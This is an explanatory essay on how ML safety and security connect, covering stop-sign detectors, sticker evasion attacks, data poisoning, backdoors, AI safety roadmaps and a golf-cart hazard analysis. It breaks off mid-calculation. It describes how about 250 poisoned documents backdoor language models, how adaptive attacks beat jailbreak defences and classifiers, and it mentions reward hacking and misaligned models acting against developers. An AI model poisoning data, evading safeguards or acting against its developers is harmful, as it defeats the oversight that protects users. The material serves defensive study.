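# Security in safety roadmaps for machine-learning systems, and the integration of ML development with software engineering

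## Safety, security and the making of a learned system

A machine-learning system is a computer system with at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions that someone wrote. Cars use learned components to read road signs, and hospitals use them to sort scans. People planning for the safety of these systems used to worry mostly about accidents, such as a robot knocking something over or a classifier receiving an image unlike any in its training data. A separate research community studied attacks. Researchers, companies and authorities have since begun to address accidents and attacks together. Many of them also want to put learned components through the written requirements, reviews, tests and controlled releases that software engineers have long used for ordinary programs.

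### One missed stop sign

A stop-sign detector is a small system in which accidents and attacks are hard to separate. A camera behind the windscreen sends images to a neural network. For each object it finds, the network outputs a box, a class ("stop sign") and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ordinary code then discards every box with a confidence below a threshold, and the car brakes for any stop sign that remains.

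The sign has to register early enough. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, did their work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and used this formula for the stopping distance in metres:

d = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

Here s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 miles per hour, with one second to react, a car needs 25.84 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet. If the car detects a sign at a shorter distance, it is too late for a comfortable stop.

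Fog can make a detector miss a sign. Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors, mostly in a driving simulator, and found that fog and a low sun harmed detection most. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), an experiment on detecting drones rather than signs, shows the mechanism clearly. Fog lowered the contrast between target and background until confidence fell below the threshold and the detection was lost. The remaining detections were still well placed, and the steepest losses came in light to moderate fog. A car on the road sees the same sign in many frames, though, which helps a great deal. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) covers signs from more than 60 countries and links detections across frames. Fog was the worst condition in that study, yet the miss ratio was only 0.72%.

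The cause can also lie earlier, in the labels. Engineers train detectors on images in which people have drawn a box around each object, and people miss some objects. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had several annotators recheck four public image collections, including COCO, on which the detectors in the NIST study were trained. The recheck raised the number of labelled objects in COCO's 5,000 validation images by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. Wrong class names were rare, and the main problem was missing boxes, mostly for small objects. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class was fairly certain, the number of missing boxes on COCO fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

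A stop sign 50 metres away is a small object in an image. If many such signs in the training images have no box, training pushes the detector to treat them as background, and the miss will not count as an error on a test set with the same gaps. The effect on training is an inference from how detectors learn, since Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated COCO's validation images, not its training images.

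*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes how Evtimov and colleagues computed a pattern of stickers that made a classifier read a real stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in the laboratory, and then tested such signs from a moving vehicle. The evidence that such attacks work on production cars is much weaker. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four recent car models against three published methods for hiding signs, with three runs for each of 30 combinations of method, sign and car. Two combinations, both of which hid the stop sign from the same car, worked every time, and the other 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had tested transfer between research models.

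Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory is a major reason the stickers mostly failed. Three of the four models remembered a sign they had seen until they had driven past it, so a sticker has to work at every moment of the approach. The reasoning is sound, but their results fit it poorly. The stickers fooled only one car, which has this memory, and failed on the one car without it. Only two of the four cars could read stop signs, so the question remains open. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that an attacker can more simply put a bag over a sign or knock it down, and that a self-driving car must cope with missing signs anyway.

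Finally, someone may have tampered with the training. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint Microsoft and Harvard catalogue of accidental and deliberate failures, describes a street-sign classifier that researchers had rigged to mistake stop signs for speed limits only when a particular sticker was on the sign. One way to do this is to add images of stop signs with the sticker, labelled as speed limits, to the training data.

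These cases look alike to the driver but need very different repairs: collecting images taken in fog, labelling the data a second time, building a detector that resists crafted patterns, and controlling who can access the training data.

### Where safety ends and security begins

Safety means keeping a system from harming people, property or its surroundings, whatever the cause. Security means protecting a system, its data and its model from deliberate interference, theft or misuse.

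A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. In the example, the hazard is a car approaching a stop sign at speed without having detected it. Whether anyone gets hurt depends on what else is at the junction, so *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2022) treats safety as a property of the whole system in its environment. A detector on a laboratory bench has an error rate, but it is neither safe nor unsafe.

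A threat is a deliberate action that could compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. As Siva Kumar and colleagues define them, a system has confidentiality if only authorised parties can see its data and model, integrity if only they can change it, and availability if they can reach it. The person with the stickers is carrying out a threat, and the missed sign that results is a hazard.

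Researchers draw the boundary between safety and security in different places. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes them by what needs protection. Safety protects the surroundings from the system, and security protects the system from malicious actors. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by whether the cause of harm is malicious, using the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, catches random corruption, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Detecting that change requires a code that depends on a secret key.

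The two accounts agree about the fog case but disagree about a crash caused by a sticker. Qi and colleagues treat the corrupted detection as a security failure and the crash as a safety matter, so a safety plan has to account for attackers. Lin and colleagues define safety as the avoidance of *unintended* harm, which seems to make the whole episode a security matter. However, they don't apply this definition consistently, because they also call it a safety failure when an attacker hijacks a car and it crashes. The definition of safety above includes the words "whatever the cause", which is consistent with Qi and colleagues' view. Others divide the field differently. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, for example, separates alignment from both safety and security.

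The dispute matters because accident prevention and defence against attack use different methods. As Qi and colleagues explain, people who work on accidents usually estimate how often each kind of failure occurs and try to reduce the average. If L(θ, x) is the loss of a detector with parameters θ on image x, accident prevention minimises the mean of L over the images the car is likely to meet, while defence against attack minimises the maximum of L over the images an attacker could produce. A failure that would happen by chance once in a million trips can happen on every trip if an attacker can trigger it, and even long records of past accidents are little help in estimating that risk.

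Funding has also been split between safety and security. Qi and colleagues note that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for that research in a separate programme. The distinction is harder to express in Chinese, because the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) proposes using *anbao* for security, so that engineers can write the two down separately before they study how one affects the other.

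In *Security-First AI*, Tallam (2025), writing from a security company, calls security the layer on which all other protections rest. This is true of any safeguard that an attacker could switch off, but a detector that nobody can tamper with will still miss the sign in fog.

### Two lifecycles

Engineers who build ordinary software start from requirements, such as "the car shall stop at a stop sign". They design a program to meet the requirements, write the code, test it, release it and maintain it. In a well-run project, a reviewer can pick any requirement and find the code that fulfils it and the test that checks that code.

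The stop-sign detector learns to recognize signs from images, not from code that describes a red octagon. Its makers collect and label images, train a network on them, evaluate it on images they held back, deploy it and monitor it on the road. The choice of images determines much of what a requirements document and a design would otherwise specify. If nobody collected images of signs in fog, the detector in effect has no requirement to recognize them.

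| Ordinary software | Learned component | Attacks that enter here |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design: engineers write down what the program must do and how its parts fit | Data: engineers collect and label examples | Data poisoning |
| Code: programmers write the instructions | Training: an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to fit the examples | Backdoors |
| Test: each test checks a stated requirement | Evaluation: engineers measure error rates on held-back examples | None new, but a backdoor can pass unnoticed |
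| Release | Deployment | Evasion, model theft |
| Maintenance: programmers correct the code | Monitoring: engineers watch for errors and retrain on new data | Data poisoning again, through the new data |

The rows match only loosely. Developing a real car also involves both lifecycles at once, because the detector sits among ordinary code that reads the camera, applies the threshold and controls the brakes.

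Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model, activated by a trigger the attacker chose. It often arrives with a ready-made model or through a contractor who does the training. An evasion attack, or adversarial example, is an input crafted to make a trained model err, such as the sticker. Model theft is copying a model without authorisation, either by taking its files or by querying it until a replica gives the same answers.

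Siva Kumar and colleagues observe that in evasion, in much poisoning and in theft by query, the attacker breaks no access rule. Researchers copied a credit-risk model on a commercial service in ten minutes with 1,150 queries, all of a kind that any customer could send. Passwords and permissions give little protection against such attacks, which matters for anyone who hopes to leave machine-learning security to the existing security department. Evaluation can also miss a backdoor, because the model still does well on nearly all inputs, including those the buyer held back for testing.

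"Integrating" safety with security, or machine learning with software engineering, can mean sharing the analysis, the process or the release decision, and an organisation can do one without the others. In a shared analysis, engineers start from the losses they want to prevent and work back to the causes, whether accidental, such as fog, or deliberate, such as an attacker's stickers. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) describes a safety method, STPA, and its security offshoot, which use the same basic steps to find hazards and vulnerabilities respectively. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) describes a more modest version, in which security engineers receive the safety team's existing analysis, because the hazards and protective mechanisms it lists are also worth attacking. A shared process puts the work on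 learned components and the work on security into the same schedule as the rest of the software. Microsoft did this when it changed its development process so that engineers who build machine-learning systems draw up a threat model, an account of who might attack and how, before the system goes into production. A shared release decision means that the same people review the evidence on accidents and on attacks before the product ships, and can refuse on either ground. Zhao describes a case where this would matter. The safety argument for a self-driving car is that every identified hazard has a remedy, but an attacker then gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that changes the perception threshold. Reviewers who see only the hazard analysis may never ask about the signature check.

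## The 2021 roadmap for ML safety and the roadmaps that followed

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential early roadmap for ML safety, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) dealt with accidents and left attacks aside. They defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that arises from the poor design of real-world systems. In the introduction, they listed security, privacy and fairness among the concerns that AI raises and strongly supported work on these, but wrote that they would discuss a different class of problem.

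"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its five problems with a fictional office-cleaning robot and groups them by where the designer went wrong. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way (a negative side effect). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may disable its own vision (reward hacking). In other cases, the designer knows the right objective but can't check it often enough. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but nobody wants to answer a question about every object (scalable oversight). Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right. The robot may try a wet mop on an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration) or apply habits it learned in an office to a factory floor (distributional shift). A stop-sign detector trained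 on images without fog also has the problem of distributional shift.

Amodei and colleagues looked for remedies for side effects mostly in the objective and the training. The simplest is a penalty d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the room's present state and its initial state, but a robot with that penalty would also resist changes that people make. A better penalty compares the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing, although doing nothing is a poor baseline for a robot holding a heavy box. This is ordinary machine-learning research in that it changes what the system learns and doesn't involve written requirements, reviews or release decisions.

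The 2016 taxonomy places every fault in the technical design process. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real-world cases to look for difficulties that such frameworks miss. Attackers are an obvious candidate, because they fit the 2016 headings badly. Poisoned training data would count as "poorly curated" data, which is true but omits that someone introduced the errors deliberately.

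### Attackers in all four areas

Five years later, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues published what they called a new roadmap, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021). Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the 2016 paper. The roadmap lists twelve problems in four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. An appendix marks six of the problems, including at least one in each area, as helping against "adversaries and deception".

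Robustness covers both rare events and attackers. The rare events include stop signs that a car should ignore, such as one on a shirt, on the side of a bus or upside down in a traffic officer's hand. The attackers are those who craft evasion attacks, and here Hendrycks and colleagues thought that researchers had settled on too narrow a problem. In the standard version, the attacker takes an input x with the correct label y and looks for a change δ that makes the classifier f err:

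f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is a limit that researchers usually set so low that a person would hardly notice the change. Real attackers don't have to keep their changes that small. Malware has to get past the detector but doesn't have to resemble a harmless program, and someone uploading a copyrighted image can rotate it. The stickers on the stop sign are visible too. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore asked for tests with visible attacks and with attacks the designers did not know about in advance. They rated robustness to attack, one of the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, as the least neglected of the twelve problems, but they rated robustness to *unforeseen* attackers as still fairly neglected.

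They also suggested, as a research direction rather than a finding, that a system built to withstand the worst an attacker could do might cope better with rare accidents. If so, one training method could serve both safety and security.

Under monitoring, the roadmap covers both people who misuse a model and attackers who hide backdoors in one. People who misuse a model have reason to try new methods because operators already watch for the old ones, so Hendrycks and colleagues call for detectors that flag unfamiliar activity and refer it to a human. These detectors also need a low rate of false alarms, or their operators will stop paying attention. As an example of a backdoor, they describe a face-recognition system that controls access to a building and works normally, except that it admits an attacker who wears a particular piece of jewellery. An attacker can write such a backdoor directly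 into the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or plant it by poisoning the training data. They warned that poisoning was getting easier because developers had begun to train on text, images and code that anyone can post online, and because many products now derive from a single upstream model. They proposed competitions in which some researchers hide backdoors and others try to find them.

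Alignment, in their usage, means giving a system objectives that match human values and making sure it pursues them. The attacker here can be another model. Engineers often train one neural network to score how good an outcome is, and then a second to get high scores. The second network tends to find inputs that the first scores too highly, much as an evasion attack finds inputs that a classifier gets wrong. So reward hacking, which was classed as an accident in 2016, became partly a problem of robustness to attack. This can happen without anyone intending harm, so it is awkward to classify under a definition of security that requires a malicious person.

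Systemic safety concerns the environment in which a model runs. An attacker who breaks into the ordinary software around a model can take control of the whole system without touching the model itself. Some models may also be too dangerous to let spread, so their owners need to keep them on secure computers. Hendrycks and colleagues added that models trained for hacking might one day reduce the skill an attack requires, though they called the severity of this risk speculative.

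The 2021 roadmap's main answer to these dangers is to use machine learning for defence, with models that detect intruders, find vulnerabilities in code and write patches. This is a natural proposal for an audience of machine-learning researchers, but it leaves out much of what a security department would ask for first, such as control over access to the training data and the weights. Red-teaming, meaning authorised attempts to attack one's own system to find its weaknesses, appears only in the appendix, in a sentence about protocols that the field should establish.

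### Two arguments about engineering

Hendrycks and colleagues open with a reason to start early. They write that about 75% of the most critical decisions that determine a system's safety occur early in its development. They attribute this figure, which came from work on aircraft, to Frola and Miller's *System Safety in Aircraft Acquisition*, written for the US Department of Defense in 1984. They also cite *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2012 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

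NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) gives a similar figure, placing 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety in concept development, requirements definition and architectural design. Frola and Miller's figure covers only the *most critical* decisions. Both are shares of decisions, not accidents, and depend on what an analyst counts as one decision. They are safer to read as experienced engineers' rules of thumb than as measurements that would carry over to neural networks.

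Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that the practices of hardware and software engineering will not be enough. The training algorithm sets a network's weights, and nobody can tell what the weights do by reading them. Testing a network on particular cases shows little about how it will behave in others. A network also lacks modularity, meaning that it does not divide into parts that engineers can understand and change separately. The source of an error is therefore hard to locate, and a short patch will not make the network free of errors. Large models also acquire abilities that their designers did not plan. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that we should expect software methods to fall short for learned systems, just as safety methods for electromechanical hardware fell short for the new problems of software.

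The statistic from aircraft procurement may not carry over to learned systems if the methods of older engineering don't, but the mechanism behind it does. Later work builds on early choices, so reversing them means redoing that work. Suppose a team collects no images of fog and gives the car a single camera with no fallback. Engineers who discover a mistake in an ordinary program can sometimes correct a few lines. This team has to collect new data, retrain and test everything again, and may need to add a sensor. The lack of short patches makes a bad early decision harder to correct, so here the second argument supports the first.

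The support fails where a hazard can't be known early. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that learned arithmetic as it grew larger, without anyone setting out to teach it. Users of another model found only after its release that adding the name of a video-game engine to a request markedly improved the pictures. A requirements review could not have dealt with a dangerous ability of this kind, because nobody would have known of it until training was over. For learned components, "early" therefore has to mean the choice of data, sensors, permissions and fallbacks, and the team still needs a serious test after training, with the option of not releasing the model. The two arguments are compatible on this reading, which Hendrycks and colleagues leave room for, since they say only that one cannot rely *exclusively* on existing practice.

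The 75% figure also describes the development of a single system, so it does not directly support the 2021 roadmap's conclusion that a whole research community should start work now. The roadmap's other examples fit that conclusion better. The Internet's designers did not build in safety or security, and decades of patches have not made up for that. In the nineteenth century, a peer-reviewed proof of the four-colour theorem stood for years before anyone noticed the flaw, which suggests that safety methods also need time for others to find their flaws.

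### Three later roadmaps

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, begins with engineering practice. Its opening chapter describes the V-model, a development process drawn as a V. Engineers move down the left side from requirements to detailed design, then up the right side through tests that check each level against the matching level on the left. The purpose is to catch errors early, because late ones cost far more to fix. More recently, teams have used DevOps, a continuous loop of development, release and monitoring, which suits models that need regular retraining.

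The committee defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk is below what society will tolerate. Standards express this as safety integrity levels from 1 to 4. A traffic light might need level 1, and an aircraft's flight controls level 4. In many industries the developer must also present a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. This approach has a strong record. At the 2022 rate, a person who took one commercial jet flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

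In this account of safety engineering, harm comes from faults, situations beyond the system's abilities, foreseeable misuse and human error, such as a passenger accidentally blocking a sensor. It leaves out attackers, who would be hard to add to a measure of risk that depends on frequency. Attackers also look for conditions that the system's designers did not consider, and the committee points out that a safety case holds only if the system operates in conditions similar to those the designers considered.

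Google DeepMind's roadmap almost reverses these priorities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match skilled people across most mental tasks. It divides the risks by who or what drives them. In *misuse*, the user is the adversary. In *misalignment*, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent. *Mistakes* are harms that the system causes without knowing it, and *structural risks* arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and systems. The roadmap addresses only misuse and misalignment.

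Shah and colleagues propose that developers counter misuse by testing for dangerous capabilities, then protecting the model's weights from theft, restricting who may use those capabilities, and monitoring use. They propose two defences against misalignment. Developers try to train the model to behave well, and they also surround it with monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training fails. The second defence applies computer security to the model itself, treating it like an untrustworthy employee. The word "security" in the title therefore covers threats from the model as well as from outsiders, and the same access controls guard against both thieves and the model.

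They set mistakes aside because they think standard safety engineering, such as testing, can greatly reduce the risk of severe harm from mistakes. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues expected software safety methods to fall short for learned systems. The disagreement partly reflects the kind of system involved, since a developer can release a chatbot in stages and withdraw it, while a car has to brake the first time. For perception in vehicles, the 2021 position seems stronger. Penquitt and colleagues found that standard image datasets lack some bounding boxes, and test data can have the same gaps as training data.

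Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a different kind of roadmap, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and most recently updated it on 19 October 2026. It sets company goals with target dates for security, safeguards (preventing dangerous use), alignment and policy. Security here means preventing the theft, sabotage or manipulation of models. The largest security goal is to complete, by 1 July 2027, a strong majority of a list of improvements that protect the weights and the training process. In October the company added the physical security of data centres to this goal, as its own building programme grew.

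Anthropic's "eyes on everything" goal, due on 1 January 2027, covers both security and development practice. The company wants to keep central records of all critical development activity and use AI to search them for signs of trouble from outside attackers, staff or models. Part of this resembles the audit trails used in other industries. However, the roadmap has no equivalent of the V-model's requirements. Complete records would show who changed the training data and when, but not whether the data were adequate for the job.

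The revisions to the roadmap show what gets in the way of security work. According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of completed and altered targets, the company planned "moonshot" security projects in February 2026, including one to simulate research on isolated networks under extreme protection. In May it moved that project's first deadline from the middle of the month to the end of September so that staff could work on the list of ordinary improvements instead. It also wrote that month that its first discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments and measured how much they would reduce productivity, but had not concentrated on the matching physical controls. Outsiders can check little beyond whether a date has moved, because the company judges its own progress and leaves some details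 out of the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers. It shares the full text with its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that a few crafted items posted online could plant a backdoor in a model. Many researchers assumed that an attacker targeting a large language model would need to control a certain percentage of its training data. If that were true, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would have to write proportionally more.

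Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested the assumption together in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a passage from an ordinary document, then a trigger word, then several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To separate the effect of model size from that of data volume, the researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three random seeds for each configuration,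 they trained 72 models.

One hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough to backdoor models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents were about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the smaller data sets used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task.

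The main experiment tested gibberish output, a mild harm that makes a good test because it is easy to measure. The researchers did not establish that a near-constant number of poisoned documents would be enough for more complicated behaviour, such as writing insecure code on cue, or for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filtering. Even so, after this experiment developers can no longer assume that the volume of their data protects them.

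It also shows how little a spot check can do. Suppose that a corpus has N documents, of which 250 are poisoned, and that a reviewer reads n of them at random. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned document is roughly

1 − e^(−250n/N)

To have an even chance of coming across a poisoned document, a reviewer has to read about one document in every 360, or nearly 2.8 million in a corpus of a billion. The reviewer would still have to recognise the poisoned document, and subtly wrong code may not stand out the way random gibberish does.

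This calculation helps in judging some of the checks in Anthropic's roadmap. Anthropic ran an oversight process on a representative sample of its later-stage training data, looking for conflicts with the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The process found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and the company no longer runs it routinely. Sampling is a reasonable way to find common conflicts of this kind but would be a poor way to find rare, deliberate ones.

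Another project checks that the outputs of a deployed model come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built a prototype of this "inference verification" by the end of September 2026. During that work it began signing all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless fault. The technique guards against an intruder who swaps or alters the model after training. A model with a backdoor from poisoned data would still pass the check, because its outputs do come from the approved weights. Protection against poisoning has to come earlier, from control over the data and tests of the finished model, so the 2021 argument about early decisions applies to deliberate attacks too.

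### Defences against attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and designs the attack to get round it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. They cited, among other papers, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which defeated thirteen published defences for classifiers. Defences for language models have had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve recent defences against jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and against instructions hidden in the material a model reads. The original papers reported that almost no attacks succeeded against most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

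A simple inequality explains much of the gap between the original reports and the later tests. Let L(θ, a) be the damage that attack a does to a system with parameters θ. The inventors of a defence usually try it against a set A₀ of known attacks, while a real attacker can choose from a larger set A:

max over A₀ of L(θ, a) ≤ max over A of L(θ, a)

The published result is therefore only a lower bound on the worst case. A test on known attacks can show that a defence is bad, but not that it is good. Mathematical certificates avoid this problem by proving that no attack of a stated kind succeeds. However, the kind must be fixed in advance, usually as the sort of small change δ that Hendrycks and colleagues thought too narrow.

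The practical alternative is to attack one's own system as hard as possible before others do. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate models that block dangerous requests and answers. These in effect compensate for flaws that nobody can fix in the network itself. The company runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and in February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would do at least as well as all those outsiders together. In October it declared the goal met, ahead of the January 2027 target. Its automated system was compared with the best human submissions on eight questions about biological weapons, for each of three generations of classifier. It beat the best submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. Anthropic reports that the system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks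 or months.

The comparison is fairly convincing evidence about attack, because it uses the same questions and classifiers for both sides and the result is lopsided. It is narrower than the original goal, which named chemical as well as biological weapons, and Anthropic had not published the details when it announced the result. The result is discouraging for defence. If a company can automate the search for weaknesses and finish in two days, a well-funded attacker may eventually do the same, though probably without the company's knowledge of its own safeguards. Anthropic promises to keep its protections rigorous but writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

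Defences work better when they limit an attacker's attempts. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it might be feasible to defend a model that its owner keeps private, especially if attackers can make few or no queries. The production cars that Wang and colleagues tested ignored most of the stickers that fool research models, possibly in part because of the system around the detector. Attackers can get around a query limit, however, by spreading their queries over many accounts. Another of Anthropic's goals for January 2027 is an automated system that investigates patterns across many users, beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products.

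## One hazard analysis for accidents and attacks on an autonomous test vehicle

The roadmaps set out research problems for a whole field, but the engineers of a single vehicle need a list of the ways it could hurt someone, and they have to decide whether to include attacks. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) argued in *Security-Informed Safety* that safety analysis should count attacks among the causes of hazards. This approach, called security-informed safety, grew out of work on large infrastructure at Adelard, a British consultancy, which later tried it on an autonomous golf cart with a learned component.

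### The same hazards with different odds

Safety systems now contain ordinary commercial parts and communicate over standard networks. Safety engineers had often assumed that attackers could not reach such systems, either because the hardware and software were custom-made or because an "air gap" meant they had no network connection. Bloomfield and colleagues argued that the air gap often does not exist.

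In their account, adding attackers to the analysis does not change the hazards. A cart that drives towards a person without braking is dangerous whether mud or a saboteur has covered the camera. But the analysts may change their judgement of how likely the hazard is to end in an accident, because they can no longer assume that nobody wants one. One exception is leaks of design information, which the paper treats as new hazards because they could help someone plan an attack.

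Bloomfield and colleagues tried the idea on an outline safety case for a small device, such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump. The outline's top claim is that the device delivers its service properly. Below that are claims that it works properly now and will continue to, and then claims about its configuration, its users' training, its supply chain and its design. Considering attackers affected a large part of this structure. The claim about the future, which had covered events such as component failures, now had to cover malicious events too. The claim that customers receive a device equivalent to the one the evaluators tested became more important, because someone could tamper with it on the way. Developers also had to consider that a software tool might insert malicious code or be made to leave problems out of its report.

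For a learned component, the supply chain includes the training data and any model or software the developers took from elsewhere. If the evaluators missed a backdoor in a ready-made network, the outline's claim that the evaluated device is sound would fail. The separate claim about equivalence would still hold, because the buyer would receive exactly the device the evaluators had approved.

### The cart and its hazard log

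Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, analysed a modified Yamaha golf cart meant to serve as a taxi on private property. Their analysis was part of TIGARS, a British and Japanese project. The cart was a research vehicle, and its builders did not follow any automotive standard.

A neural network called YOLO finds people, vehicles and other objects in images from the cart's stereo camera. The cart estimates distances from the difference between the two camera views and from a lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses. A fusion component combines the results, and a planner then sets the target speed according to what is ahead and how far away it is. The lidar also acts as a safety monitor, meant to cover the camera's blind spot and trigger the brakes if something comes too close. The team concentrated on three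 interfaces (places where one component passes data to another) around object detection and fusion.

The analysis used a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), an established method in which specialists go through a diagram of a system together. At each interface, they pair a guideword, which is a short prompt for something that could go wrong, with the data that should pass through. Data-flow guidewords concern whether and when the data arrive, and data-value guidewords concern what the data contain. For example, pairing "no action" with camera images gives the deviation of a missing image. The specialists then write down what could cause the deviation, what hazard would follow and what safeguards exist.

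In a security-informed HAZOP, security experts join the discussion and deliberate acts count as possible causes. The general method also adds security guidewords, but the team kept a standard set for the cart. That set may be too general for a neural network. Molloy (2022) proposed choosing guidewords specifically for perception systems, so that analysts consider the surroundings and how machine learning fails.

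The team assumed a capable attacker with expert knowledge of the golf cart, because once a vehicle is on sale, anyone can buy one, study it and practise attacking it.

One of the three deviations below, the missing image, comes from the team's hazard log. The other two present the team's test results and written discussion in a similar form, with illustrative entries where the team gave none.

| Deviation | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
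|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image arrives from the camera | Hardware failure | Tampering with the lens | Unnecessary emergency stop | Existing: lidar cross-check, checks before each test. Recommended: automatic checks that the camera feed is alive and the image is good enough |
| An object at a safe distance appears too close | Distance measurements that vary from frame to frame | Someone inserts one false brake signal (illustrative) | The cart brakes to a complete stop and cannot speed up before then | Proposed: brake only after several signals in a row |
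| The planner receives wrong data | Software fault (illustrative) | Someone falsifies the data | The cart hits an obstacle that the lidar has detected, or stops in the middle of a junction | Messages that carry proof of their sender, and a brake that the planner cannot override (illustrative) |

An unnecessary stop counts as a hazard because the vehicle may stop in a dangerous place. The cart's designers had made it stop when its cruise control failed, a natural choice for safety. Netkachova and Bloomfield, in *Security Informed Safety*, point out that many railway systems and power plants also stop when something fails, which makes them relatively easy to disable, since an attacker only has to trigger the protection.

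The missing image shows why it helps to analyze accidents and attacks together. One check of the camera feed can detect both a broken camera and a covered lens, whereas two separate teams might have specified nearly the same check twice. The check would not detect a crafted pattern on an object in a clear image, because the image quality is fine.

The attack on the planner could do the most damage, even though the planner contains no learned component. Someone who can falsify the planner's input data does not need to fool the neural network, so a more robust network would not stop them. A HAZOP is a discussion around a diagram, so it can show what false data could do but not how hard they would be to insert. The team had carried out only the preliminary analysis, which is the fourth step of a seven-step risk assessment. In the fifth and sixth steps, analysts work out specific attacks and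 rank them by the ability they require and the harm they could do.

Laboratory tests gave reason to doubt the lidar cross-check, one of the safeguards in the log. The team ran the cart on rollers and put a panel with a picture of a car in front of it. YOLO often classified the whole panel as a "bed", probably because of the blank white space around the car. The lidar, which was meant to help cover the camera's blind spot, sometimes missed obstacles there or measured their distance poorly. The team had not seen either problem in a fully virtual simulation. The laboratory was small and the team had to scale down the cart's distances and speeds, so these results are weak evidence of how often the cart would fail outdoors. They do show that a lidar cross-check listed in a hazard log needs to be tested.

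### Why random-failure estimates break down

Engineers often justify a second sensor by multiplying probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the camera and its network miss one person in 1,000 and the lidar misses one in 100. If the two fail independently, the cart misses a person only when both fail:

p = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

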